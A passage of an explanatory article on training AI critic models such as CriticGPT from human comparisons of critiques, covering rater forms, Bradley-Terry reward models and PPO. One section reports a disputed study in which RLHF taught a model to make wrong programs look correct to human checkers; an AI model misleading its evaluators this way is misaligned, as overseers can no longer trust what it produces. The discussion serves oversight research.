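# Training AI critics on human comparisons of critiques

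## Background: why critics are trained, and why people compare critiques

A critic is a language model that takes a question and an answer and writes a critique pointing out errors in the answer. The answer usually comes from another language model, and the critique usually consists of several comments, each about a quoted passage. Developers train critics because people increasingly have to judge answers that they cannot easily check alone. One way to train a critic is to ask people which of several critiques of the same answer are better, then adjust the critic to write more of the kind they prefer.

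A two-line Python function can serve as an example. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that returns `n` empty lists, which the programmer will then fill one by one, and a model answers:

```python
def make_rows(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

The answer creates only one inner list, although it looks right and Python prints five empty lists when `n` is five. Multiplying a list repeats references to the same items instead of copying them, as D'Aprano (2021) explained in *Shallow copy occurs when list multiplication is used to create nested lists*, a discussion on Python's issue tracker. In *Nested use of replication operator on lists*, Stepp (2018) passed on a demonstration in which a programmer builds five inner lists this way, appends 1 to the first, and finds it in all five. A useful critique of `make_rows` would quote the second line and explain that all `n` entries refer to one list,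 so changing any of them changes them all.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers train such critics with a method that they already use for chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but nobody can write down a formula for one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied it to GPT-2, an early language model from the company OpenAI. The method has three steps:

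1. The language model writes several outputs for the same input, and a person picks the best. Ziegler and colleagues showed four outputs at a time, which spreads the effort of reading the input over more judgments.
2. The developers fit a reward model to these choices. The reward model takes an input and an output and returns a number, and training pushes that number up for the outputs that people picked and down for the rest.
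3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its outputs get higher numbers from the reward model. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

The method is affordable because no person has to look at the outputs during the third step. Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 human choices to make GPT-2 continue stories in a more descriptive style, and people preferred the new continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

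The third step needs a brake. The reward model has learned from outputs of a particular kind, and its numbers mean little for text that looks very different. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward model's number:

$$R = r - \beta \left[ \log \pi(y|x) - \log \rho(y|x) \right]$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output, $r$ is the reward model's score for that output, and $R$ is the reward used in training. $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to the output, and $\rho(y|x)$ is the probability that the original model assigned to it. A penalty lowers $R$ for outputs that training has made much more probable, and $\beta$ sets the size of that penalty.

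The penalty limits how far the model drifts, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the human choices. This is the method's weak point, because people who cannot check an output reward what looks right. Ziegler and colleagues ran into a mild form of this when they trained GPT-2 to summarise. After 60,000 human labels, the model mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The labelers still preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries, by 96% to 4% on the Reddit posts and 84% to 16% on the news. They had been told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and a labeler can check for copying very quickly. Copying did keep the summaries accurate (26 of 30 and 29 of 30, by the researchers' own count), so the labelers were not wrong about the facts, but they rewarded a property that was quick to verify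 rather than what the researchers wanted.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a worse case, in which a model learned to make wrong answers look correct. In the programming experiment, people had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. In a pilot study, people had typically written two or three simple tests per program, so during training the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. `make_rows` would pass most simple tests, since its output has the right length and prints correctly. People approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs after the model was trained, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct, and they accepted wrong programs 18.3 points more often.

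These figures are in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and attributed much of the result to major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, it did not support the original claim. They acknowledge that their evidence "is not comprehensive", so it seems best not to rely on the figures either way. The underlying concern needs less evidence, since a reward model that predicts human judgments will also predict the mistaken ones.

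The problem also grows as models improve. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its mistakes become subtler, and so harder for the people who compare its answers to notice.

### The critic as help for a human judge

A critic is meant to help people judge answers. Someone who reads a critique before judging an answer may notice an error they would have missed. This assumes that the critique is easier to evaluate than the answer, as Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Their example is that "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs".

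`make_rows` shows why one might believe this. A reader has to know how Python multiplies lists, or happen to try the one kind of test that exposes the bug, to find it unaided. But a reader given a critique that describes the bug can check it in under a minute, with no special knowledge, by appending something to one inner list and looking at the others.

Saunders and colleagues tested the idea on summaries. They trained a critic to imitate critiques written by people. Other people then listed the flaws in a summary, some with eight of the critic's suggestions and some without. With suggestions, they found something to criticise in 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% without, and took about the same time.

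That could be good or bad, because people who see eight suggested flaws may accept some that are not real. To rule this out, Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of some summaries to include a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw and record it. People found the recorded flaw 45% of the time with the critic's help and 27% of the time without it. The writers also judged each criticism and accepted about the same share from both groups (71% with help, 73% without). So the additional criticisms were generally valid, although people with help still missed more than half of the deliberate flaws.

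Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested more directly whether judging a critique is easier than writing one. They gave 32 people with bachelor's degrees multiple-choice questions in five subjects, taken from Chinese school, university and civil service examinations. In the first stage, a participant only answered the question. In the second, a participant read two earlier answers, criticised them and then gave an answer. In the third, a participant read two answers and two critiques, judged the critiques and then gave an answer. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose from 66% to 83% to 91% across the three stages, while the time per question stayed at roughly fifteen minutes.

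Much of that rise comes from seeing other people's work. To account for this, the researchers compared each judge of critiques with a majority vote that took the same total effort. In mathematics, a vote among people who had answered directly reached 82%, and a vote among people who had written critiques reached 87%. Across the five subjects, judging critiques beat a vote among critique writers by 0 to 4 points, and in four of them it took less time than writing a critique. These results modestly support the assumption, but they come from exam questions with only a few possible answers, where even a bad critique leaves the reader with few options to consider.

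### Why people compare critiques

The critic of 2022 learned by imitation, so nobody had to judge which of two critiques was better. Reinforcement learning requires that judgment. OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a critic for computer code built on GPT-4. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) begins its account of CriticGPT's evaluation with a hard choice between two critiques of a faulty program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the other contains only two minor quibbles, both correct.

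For `make_rows` the two critiques might run as follows:

- The `n` entries are all the same list, so a change to one changes the others. The function also crashes when `n` is zero.
- The function has no documentation. The name `n` does not tell a reader what the number counts.

The remark about zero is false, because Python returns an empty list in that case. Both remarks in the other critique, about documentation and naming, are true. A programmer who relies on that critique will still ship a broken function, while one who relies on the critique with the false remark will fix the function and waste a moment on a crash that doesn't occur.

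Running the code can confirm that the lists are shared, but no automatic test can determine how much a false alarm should count against a critique that also identifies the bug. Simple scoring rules can reward bad critiques. If the score is the share of true claims, the critique with the two quibbles wins with full marks. If the score depends only on whether the critique mentions the bug, a critic can add any number of invented problems without lowering its score, so a long list of guesses becomes a good strategy. The right balance depends on who will read the critique and how long that person needs to dismiss a false claim.

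McAleese and colleagues therefore asked people to compare four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who or what had written each one. The raters scored each critique on several qualities, such as whether it missed a severe problem, and also gave it an overall rating relative to the others. The reward model learned to predict the overall rating.

Showing critiques together has a practical advantage over asking for a score on each one alone. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggle to make fine distinctions consistently with absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as those scores in synthetic tasks. McAleese and colleagues describe human ratings as more consistent within one comparison than across different ones. A rater who has just read both critiques of `make_rows` can say which one they would rather have received, even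 if they can't say whether it deserves a five or a six.

Comparison does not remove the weak point of RLHF, because raters can misjudge critiques too. McAleese and colleagues note that style sways the choice, that an obscure claim may be hard to verify, and that raters may not notice an important problem that every critique has missed. The assumption about checking and finding does not cover missed problems. A stated error may be easy to check, but a rater who does not already know about the shared list has to find it unaided to see that a critique has left it out.

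Planting errors partly solves this problem. A person inserts a bug into a model's answer and records what it is, much as the summary writers did in 2022. People who then compare critiques of that answer know at least one thing a good critique should mention, and can easily see which critiques mention it.

### The main studies

OpenAI published the work on summaries in June 2022 and the CriticGPT paper in June 2024. The CriticGPT paper remains the central study of critics trained on human comparisons, but its evidence is more than two years old and concerns short pieces of code with no access to other files. Research from 2025 and 2026 adds experiments in which experts score critiques or people rate arguments, and records from automated code reviewers in daily use. These newer reviewers are a different kind of system from CriticGPT. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues write in *A Practical Approach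 to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that CriticGPT shaped OpenAI's methods but was not suitable for deployment. They describe its successor as an agent that can read a whole code repository and run the code before it comments.

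## What raters are asked about a critique

In 2022, raters for OpenAI answered one yes-or-no question about each critique, which was whether it was valid and helpful. In 2024, raters for CriticGPT filled in a form with six scales and wrote down their reasons. The questions matter because a model trained on ratings can learn only the distinctions that raters could record.

### The yes/no label of 2022

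For the 2022 critic, Saunders and colleagues showed raters a passage, a short model-written summary that answered a question about it, and 8 to 16 model-written critiques of the summary. Raters marked whether each critique was valid and helpful. If they found no helpful critique, they also judged whether one could exist. Otherwise, they could add a better one of their own.

The researchers trained the model on more than 41,000 of these labels, so that it learned to predict a rater's answer. They could then compute a helpfulness score for a critique that nobody had rated:

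$$\text{helpfulness score} = \frac{\Pr[\text{Yes}]}{\Pr[\text{Yes}] + \Pr[\text{No}]}$$

Here $\Pr[\text{Yes}]$ is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "Yes" after reading the passage, the question, the summary and the critique. The researchers sampled several critiques from the critic, kept the one with the highest score, and had a model use it to revise the summary. The results were noisy, but revisions based on a critique seemed to beat revisions made without one only when the researchers had used the score to choose the critique.

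The score did not affect the critic's training. Saunders and colleagues point out that a critic trained by imitation is unlikely to write anything that no rater would have written. A defect in the label could therefore lead to a poor choice among critiques, but it could not teach the critic a new bad habit, as it can under reinforcement learning.

The helpfulness label was good enough to compare critics. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (OpenAI, 2022) reports that raters found critiques written by larger models helpful more often. The label was much worse for comparing individual critiques, because raters could not record how much a problem mattered. In one published example, a summary had "principals" instead of "principles". The critic pointed this out in three slightly different wordings, and the rater marked all three as helpful. In another, a summary included the claim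 that a city was using a navy ship to move people away from coronavirus hotspots, which the article had not said. The critique that caught this got the same "Yes" as the spelling correction.

The score measures how likely a "Yes" is, not how serious the problem is, so it doesn't restore the lost information. Of the critic's eight critiques of the coronavirus summary, the one that pointed out the factual error about the ship scored 0.779, while a complaint that the last sentence was irrelevant scored 0.892. Picking the highest-scoring critique would have kept the complaint about relevance and discarded the one about the factual error.

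Saunders and colleagues tried to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones by treating a summary as bad if its best critique had a high helpfulness score. This never worked as well as having a model judge the summaries directly, however many critiques they sampled. One explanation they offer is that the score may favour nitpicks over severe problems, and they expected a model trained on severity to do better.

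The researchers already had some of the data for this. People who wrote critiques graded each one as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as severe as the one before. In some rounds, raters also marked which critiques were clearly helpful rather than nitpicky. Raters ranked the helpful critiques of each summary too, but the researchers did not use the rankings.

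A yes/no label was workable because each critique was supposed to be about one issue, and writers were instructed not to combine unrelated problems. A CriticGPT critique usually contains several comments, and some can be right while others are wrong, so whether the critique is "valid and helpful" no longer has a clear answer.

### The CriticGPT form

McAleese and colleagues split the judgment into separate items. Raters scored every critique from 1 to 7 on each scale:

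| Item | What the rater judges | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-bug inclusion | Whether the critique points out the reference bug | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
| Comprehensiveness | Whether the critique leaves out any clear and severe problem | Missing problems | All problems mentioned |
| Nitpick | Whether the critique has at least one nitpick | No | Yes |
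| Hallucinated bug ("fake problem" on the form) | Whether the critique has at least one problem that does not exist | No | Yes |
| Conciseness | How concise the critique is | Very wordy | Very concise |
| Overall rating | How good the critique is relative to the others | The worst critique | The best critique |
| Rationale | The reasons for the ratings, in writing | No scale | No scale |

High scores are good on four of the scales and bad on the nitpick and hallucinated-bug scales. The reward model learned only from the overall rating, but the researchers could use the other scores to see what a critic had become better or worse at. Giving these scores may also have made raters think about each quality before choosing an overall rating, though the paper does not test this.

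On every item except the overall rating, a 4, the middle of the scale, means "I'm unsure". The ratings for nitpicks and hallucinated bugs therefore measure how confident the rater is that there is at least one, not how many there are or how bad they are. A rater could give a 7 for hallucinated bugs to a critique with one harmless mistake or to one that is entirely invented. For conciseness, the ends of the scale describe a degree but the middle describes doubt, so a rater who thinks a critique is of average length and a rater who can't decide would both choose 4.

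The researchers told raters to favour accuracy, comprehensiveness and concision in the overall rating, and to favour critiques without nitpicks. Raters could also consider style and general usefulness. They received further guidance on what each item meant and could ask questions in a Slack channel. The reported instructions don't include weights or explain how to trade one quality off against another. These qualities often conflict, since a critique that covers more problems is longer and more likely to contain an error.

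### How a comparison works

In most of the training data, the rater had planted the reference bug. The task then had four steps:

1. The rater edits a model-written program to insert one or more subtle bugs, and describes each bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
2. The rater runs an existing critic on the edited program and checks that it misses each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this strictly.
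3. The rater sees four critiques of the edited program side by side. Three come from models. The fourth, which the researchers call the "gold critique", consists of the rater's own bug descriptions.
4. The rater fills in the form for all four critiques, with a separate score for each planted bug on critique-bug inclusion.

Checking the planted bugs against an existing critic made them noticeably subtler. It probably also made the comparisons more informative, because if every critic caught every planted bug, raters couldn't tell the critics apart on the question they can judge most reliably.

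A second, more experienced person reviewed a random selection of tasks and could check the scores against the written rationale. These reviews covered 14% of the median rater's tasks.

Hiding the source of a critique works for the three model-written ones, but a rater who has just described a bug will surely recognise their own description a few minutes later. Length would also reveal the source, because human-written critiques in the training data for edited programs average 126 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 310 for the model-written ones.

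McAleese and colleagues had other people rate some of the same critiques again, and found that raters typically gave their own critiques inflated scores. They don't report by how much. Vanity is one possible cause, but a person who planted a bug may also find their own description of it clearer than a stranger would. Raters did occasionally score a model's critique as more helpful or more comprehensive than their own.

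The unfair advantage that raters' own critiques have matters more for training than for the published results. When the researchers evaluated critics, no one rated their own critique. In a training task, though, four critiques form six pairs, and three of those pairs include the rater's own critique. The other three compare only model-written critiques, so they don't have this problem. A reward model fitted to all six pairs would learn partly from the unfair comparisons.

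### What the wording rewards

Raters judge whether a critique contains *at least one* nitpick, so one nitpick counts the same as five. Longer critiques are therefore more likely to fail this item, even if their individual comments are just as good. If each comment independently had a 10% chance of being a nitpick, a critique with two comments would have a 19% chance of containing at least one. The chance would be 34% with four comments, about the average for the main version of CriticGPT, and 57% with eight. The same arithmetic applies to hallucinated bugs.

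Length also helps a critique on other items. McAleese and colleagues compare critique-bug inclusion and comprehensiveness to recall, the share of real problems a critic finds, and note that a critic can typically raise both scores by covering more points. They found that longer critiques also contain more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. A difference between two critics on any of these four items may therefore reflect little more than a difference in length.

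The wording also means that a critique's first nitpick can move the score from 1 to 7, and a second or third cannot make it any worse. Raters can account for the extra nitpicks only in the conciseness score and the overall rating.

A different weakness of the overall rating is that it is relative, so a rater cannot use it to record that all four critiques are bad. If every critique of a program misses the one serious bug, the rater can still call one of them the best, and the reward model will learn to score critiques higher for whatever made that one slightly better. Similarly, a rater may have to call one of four excellent critiques the worst. With the yes/no label of 2022, by contrast, raters could mark every critique of a summary as unhelpful.

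The gold critique partly fixes this. It describes the planted bugs, so at least one of the four critiques always mentions them, and raters compare any model critique that misses them with one that doesn't. But it doesn't help with a serious bug that was in the program before the rater edited it. If all four critiques miss that bug, only the comprehensiveness score could reflect the omission, and only if the rater notices it. When the program has no planted bug, the comparison has no such reference point.

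### Scoring critiques of `make_rows`

The function `make_rows`, which returns the same list `n` times instead of `n` separate ones, shows how the items interact. Suppose that a rater planted this bug and now sees four critiques:

- **Bug and false claim:** all `n` entries are the same list, and the function crashes when `n` is zero (it doesn't).
- **Two quibbles:** the function has no documentation, and `n` is an unhelpful name.
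- **Bug and quibble:** all `n` entries are the same list, and the function has no documentation.
- **Gold critique:** the rater's own description of the shared list.

A careful rater might score them like this:

| Item | Bug and false claim | Two quibbles | Bug and quibble | Gold critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-bug inclusion | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Comprehensiveness | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Nitpick | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
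| Hallucinated bug | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conciseness | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Overall rating | 3 to 5 | 1 | 3 to 5 | 7 |

The critique with the false claim and the critique with two quibbles are the pair from the original dilemma. On this form the choice between them is not very close. Imagine that the rater gives each item a weight $w$ and adds up the scores, after reversing the two scales where a high score is bad. The critiques are equally concise and differ by six points on each of the other four items, so the two quibbles win only if

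$$w_{\text{hallucinated}} > w_{\text{inclusion}} + w_{\text{comprehensive}} + w_{\text{nitpick}}$$

A false claim would have to outweigh the other three items combined. A critique gets credit under two of those three for catching the shared list, which is both the reference bug and the only severe problem in the function, so catching a severe reference bug in effect counts twice.

Raters didn't calculate sums like this, but the exercise shows where their judgment decides the result. The critique with the false claim and the critique with one quibble both catch the bug and differ only in the kind of flaw they contain, so they tie if both flaws have equal weight. I expect most programmers would prefer the critique with the quibble, because they can dismiss a quibble at a glance but have to run the function to disprove the claim that it crashes. A rater who finds quibbles more irritating than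 mistakes could rank the two the other way round without breaking any reported instruction. The reward model then learns whatever mix of these preferences the raters had.

### A separate grade for nitpicks

Other researchers have since put false claims and nitpicks on a single scale, which forces them to decide which is worse. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, tested a system that criticises drafts of surveys and other behavioural studies. Language models play participants with different backgrounds and answer the draft questions, and a critic then reads their reasoning for signs that a question is flawed. Four of the researchers graded the resulting critiques:

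- **3:** ignoring the critique could seriously compromise the results of the study.
- **2:** the critique is valid, but leaving the problem in place would be a reasonable trade-off.
- **1:** the critique is immaterial, and often a nitpick.
- **0:** the critique is plainly wrong, a personal opinion or out of scope.

They marked a critique as not applicable if it was malformed or did not address the survey question, and left it out of the statistics.

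On this scale a nitpick scores lower than a valid criticism but higher than a false one, so graders don't each have to decide how much a nitpick should count. The grades are also absolute, so their averages can be read against the scale. Critiques of individual survey questions averaged 2.44 when they came from the system and 1.53 when they came from people who had been paid to take the survey, which puts the typical human comment between a nitpick and a valid point. An average of CriticGPT's overall ratings couldn't be read this way, because each rating depends on which other critiques the rater saw.

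The scale works best for critiques that make one point. A rater grading the comments on `make_rows` individually might give 3 to the shared list, 0 to the imaginary crash and 1 to each of the two quibbles. The critique with the shared list and the crash would then average 1.5, and the critique with two quibbles would average 1. A second false claim would lower the first average to 1 as well, even though only that critique mentions the bug. Grading individual comments therefore leaves open how to grade a whole critique, and researchers have to decide that before they can use reinforcement learning to train a critic that writes several comments at once.

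Code reviews can use a similar system. For *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark of automated code reviewers, three experts sorted review comments into bug hits, valid suggestions and noise. There is no category for nitpicks, so an expert has to decide whether the remark about the name `n` is a small but valid suggestion or noise.

That decision depends partly on who will read the comment. Hazra and colleagues also gave their system to 12 researchers, who tried it on their own studies and could change the severity the critic had assigned to each problem. They lowered it 199 times and raised it 51 times. A researcher running a field survey in Ethiopia liked that the system was "nitpicky", because small ambiguities in wording become expensive once interviewers are collecting answers. Researchers who brought finished studies were more inclined to dismiss some critiques as minor. Programmers differ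 in the same way. The author of a widely used library might want to hear that `n` is a poor name, while someone who will run `make_rows` once and delete it would not.

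## How rankings become a reward

Each form a rater fills in covers only four critiques, but reinforcement learning needs a score for every critique the critic writes during training. The reward model must learn from the rankings to supply those scores.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Developers usually turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every critique has a score, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one critique to the other. If critiques A and B of the same answer have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

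$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the gap is 1 and the probability is 73%.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters actually made become more probable. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{observed choice})$$

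The loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31, if the rater prefers A, and $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31, if the rater prefers B. The gradient on the gap is equal in size to the probability that the model gave to the option the rater rejected, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Comparisons that the model predicts badly therefore change it more, and those it already predicts well change it little.

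*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this loss the default objective for reward models that learn from pairs. McAleese and colleagues do not state the loss they used for CriticGPT. They write that the reward model predicts the raters' overall rankings, and that they kept their methods similar to those for ChatGPT. The closest published method is the one for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT's reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss.

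A ranking of four critiques contains six pairs. Take the four critiques of `make_rows` from the scoring example, and suppose that the reward model currently gives 2.0 to the gold critique, 1.2 to the one with the bug and a quibble, 0.2 to the one with the bug and a false claim, and −1.0 to the one with two quibbles. If the rater ranks them in that order, the losses are:

| Preferred critique | Other critique | Score gap | Probability | Loss |
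|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold critique | Bug and quibble | 0.8 | 69% | 0.37 |
| Gold critique | Bug and false claim | 1.8 | 86% | 0.15 |
| Gold critique | Two quibbles | 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 |
| Bug and quibble | Bug and false claim | 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
| Bug and quibble | Two quibbles | 2.2 | 90% | 0.11 |
| Bug and false claim | Two quibbles | 1.2 | 77% | 0.26 |

The average loss is 0.21. The model predicts the right order for every pair, but training still widens the gaps a little, since no probability has reached 100%.

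The six pairs overlap, because each critique appears in three of them. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit within a single pass through the data, so they kept the pairs from each ranking together and averaged their losses. They also dropped ties.

Reducing ratings to pairs discards information about how strong each preference was. Ratings of 7, 5, 4 and 1 produce the same six pairs as ratings of 7, 6, 5 and 4, although the first rater thought much less of the last critique. Some newer methods keep this information. *ResponseRank* (2025), for example, ranks the comparisons by strength of preference and pushes the scores further apart for the stronger ones. The plain Bradley-Terry model recovers some of it from how often one kind of critique is preferred. If raters nearly always prefer critiques that mention the planted bug,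 the model scores those critiques much higher, even though no single comparison records how strong the preference was.

### The Elo scale

McAleese and colleagues report many of their results in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model in different units. If two critics have Elo scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the probability that a rater prefers the critique from the first is

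$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 Elo points means raters prefer a critic's output 64% of the time. This rises to 76% at 200 points and 85% at 300. Each additional 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which adds fewer percentage points as the lead grows. A gap of 1 on the reward model's scale corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

However, the reward model scores individual critiques, while an Elo score rates a whole critic. Training uses the reward model's scores. The researchers calculated Elo scores from raters' judgments to describe the results, and they could also calculate a separate Elo score for each item on the form. For comprehensiveness, a score of 2 beating a 1 counts as much as a 7 beating a 1, and a tie counts as half a win and half a loss. An Elo lead in comprehensiveness therefore shows how often one critic's critiques scored higher than another's,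 but not by how much.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT, its reward model, and the ChatGPT models that the researchers compared it with all started from the same checkpoint, a saved version of a GPT-4 model. To turn a language model into a reward model, developers typically replace the last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number.

The researchers trained the reward model on all of the critique comparisons, plus as much ordinary ChatGPT preference data as their computing budget allowed, in which people had compared a chatbot's answers instead of critiques. They chose the mix that worked best on critique comparisons they had held back, but they do not report its proportions. The ChatGPT data presumably helped the reward model recognise correct code and clear writing. It may also have taught the model preferences about tone or formatting that suit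 a chatbot's answer but not a critique. The published experiments do not separate these effects.

The researchers then used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to adjust the critic. They ran it only on requests for critiques, which they took from the reward model's dataset, so the ChatGPT comparisons could influence the critic only through the reward model. One round of PPO works like this:

1. The critic writes critiques for a batch of questions and answers.
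2. The reward model scores each critique, and the developers subtract the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.
3. Another network, the value function, estimates the score that the critic should expect for this question and answer. The amount by which the actual result exceeds the estimate is the *advantage*.
4. An update makes the tokens of critiques with a positive advantage more probable, and those of critiques with a negative advantage less probable.

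A large update based on one batch could ruin the critic. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore limited the benefit of changing any token's probability too far at once. For each token, PPO maximises

$$\min\left(qA,\ \text{clip}(q,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\right)$$

Here $A$ is the advantage and $q$ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the critic wrote it. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. Ouyang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2 for InstructGPT. At that setting, if a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 10% when the critic wrote it, raising that probability above 12% does not increase the objective any further.

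Clipping limits the change from one batch, but each batch starts from the probabilities the last one left, so the critic can still change a lot over thousands of updates. The drift penalty limits the total change because it always compares the critic with the starting model. McAleese and colleagues don't give the size of their penalty, but the InstructGPT value of $\beta = 0.02$ can serve as an example. If training has made every token of a 300-token critique 10% more probable, the penalty is $0.02 \times 300 \times \log 1.1$, or about 0.57. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of that size means that raters would prefer the higher-scoring critique 64% of the time. A smaller improvement in the critique's score would not outweigh the penalty.

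A penalty doesn't help the reward model judge new kinds of critique, so developers need new comparisons for those. Ziegler and colleagues tested the value of new comparisons on summaries of Reddit posts. They kept collecting labels on the model's latest summaries and retraining the reward model. Labelers preferred the resulting summaries 71% of the time to those from a model whose reward model was trained only on labels for the original model's output. McAleese and colleagues collected critique comparisons for several months from many versions and sizes of critic, then merged them into one training set. Including critics from different stages should have made their reward model more reliable as the critic changed.

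### The size of the critique data

The paper does not state how many critiques the raters compared, but its appendix lists the total and average length of the texts in the training data. Dividing one by the other gives approximate counts:

| Text | Total tokens | Average tokens | Approximate number (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited code: questions | 798,900 | 109.58 | 7,300 |
| Edited code: model-written critiques | 6.8 million | 310.36 | 21,900 |
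| Edited code: human-written critiques | 916,000 | 125.89 | 7,300 |
| Unedited code: questions | 528,000 | 92.45 | 5,700 |
| Unedited code: model-written critiques | 5.2 million | 225.55 | 23,100 |

These counts fit the design of the task, which has three model-written critiques and one human-written critique for each edited program, and four model-written ones for each unedited program. Raters compared critiques for about 13,000 programs. The reward model for InstructGPT was trained on rankings for 33,000 prompts, so the critique data was fairly small even by the standards of 2022, which may be one reason for adding ChatGPT data.

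The counts are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the "large majority" of the training data came from edited code. Edited programs account for 56% of the tasks and slightly less than half of the model-written critiques. If every task produced six pairs, edited code contributed about 44,000 pairs and unedited code about 34,000. Half of the pairs from edited code include the rater's own description of the bug. Without those, edited code accounts for about 22,000 of the remaining 56,000 pairs, or 39%.

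Perhaps the researchers listed some unedited data that they did not use for the final models, or gave the edited data more weight in training. The paper is unclear on this. The difference matters because raters who compare critiques of unedited code must rely on their own judgment alone.

### Weights that nobody chose

The reward model learned only from the overall rating, so the other qualities on the form affect the reward only as much as they affected raters' overall judgments. Nobody set these implicit weights, which depend on what individual raters cared about.

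Suppose that `make_rows` is part of a longer answer with a second serious bug. A long critique describes both bugs, but also complains about the name `n` and claims that the function crashes when `n` is zero. A short critique describes only the shared list. Two raters agree on every item of the form and differ only in how much each item matters to them. The difference column below is positive where the long critique is better, and the weights are invented:

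| Item | Long critique | Short critique | Difference | Weight for rater 1 | Weight for rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-bug inclusion | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Comprehensiveness | 7 | 2 | +5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Nitpick | 6 | 1 | −5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Hallucinated bug | 6 | 1 | −5 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Conciseness | 3 | 7 | −4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weighted total | | | | +0.8 | −0.7 |

Rater 1 ranks the long critique first, and rater 2 ranks the short one first. Both followed the instructions, which, as far as the paper reports, left this trade-off to the raters.

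If the totals are gaps on the Bradley-Terry scale, raters like the first would prefer the long critique 69% of the time, and raters like the second 33% of the time. A reward model that learns equally from both groups will predict 51%, a gap of only 0.04, so it will treat the two critiques as almost equally good, although neither group does. If the first group completes twice as many tasks, the prediction rises to 57% and the gap to 0.28. The critic would then have more incentive to write long critiques because of who was available to work, even though the instructions stayed the same. When the gap is close to zero, a minor feature such as a more confident tone can decide which critique gets the higher reward.

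The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this disagreement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions, including that a single number determines preferences and that the rater's identity doesn't matter, and notes that real data often violate them. Critiques seem especially likely to violate them, since a critique can be good in one way and bad in another.

Researchers could estimate the average weights by checking how well the other items on the form predict the overall rating. McAleese and colleagues had the data for this but did not report such an analysis or release the dataset. Even a good estimate would be incomplete, because raters could also consider style and general usefulness, which have no separate items on the form.

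The reward model also had less information than the raters. When a program had a planted bug, raters saw a description of it. But the reward model also scored critiques of ordinary ChatGPT answers, which had no such description, so it had to estimate from the text alone whether a claimed bug was real. How heavily a rater weighs hallucinated bugs can influence the reward only if the reward model can recognise them.

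Some later critics avoid human weights by using the results of a critique as the reward. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses feedback from running the code, and *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards a critique based on preferences between the revised answers it leads to. This means nobody has to decide how bad a nitpick is, but the reward ignores whether a person would find the critique easy to read and check. *Critique-RL* (2025) also found that rewards based only on revisions were not enough to train a satisfactory critic, and describes one critic that became too conservative and encouraged the answering model to leave its answers unchanged.

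### Scores from different tasks

Raters only ever compared critiques of the same program. This leaves the reward model free to use a different zero point for every program. Suppose that $r(x,y)$ is the score of critique $y$ for a question and answer $x$, and add an amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the question and answer:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

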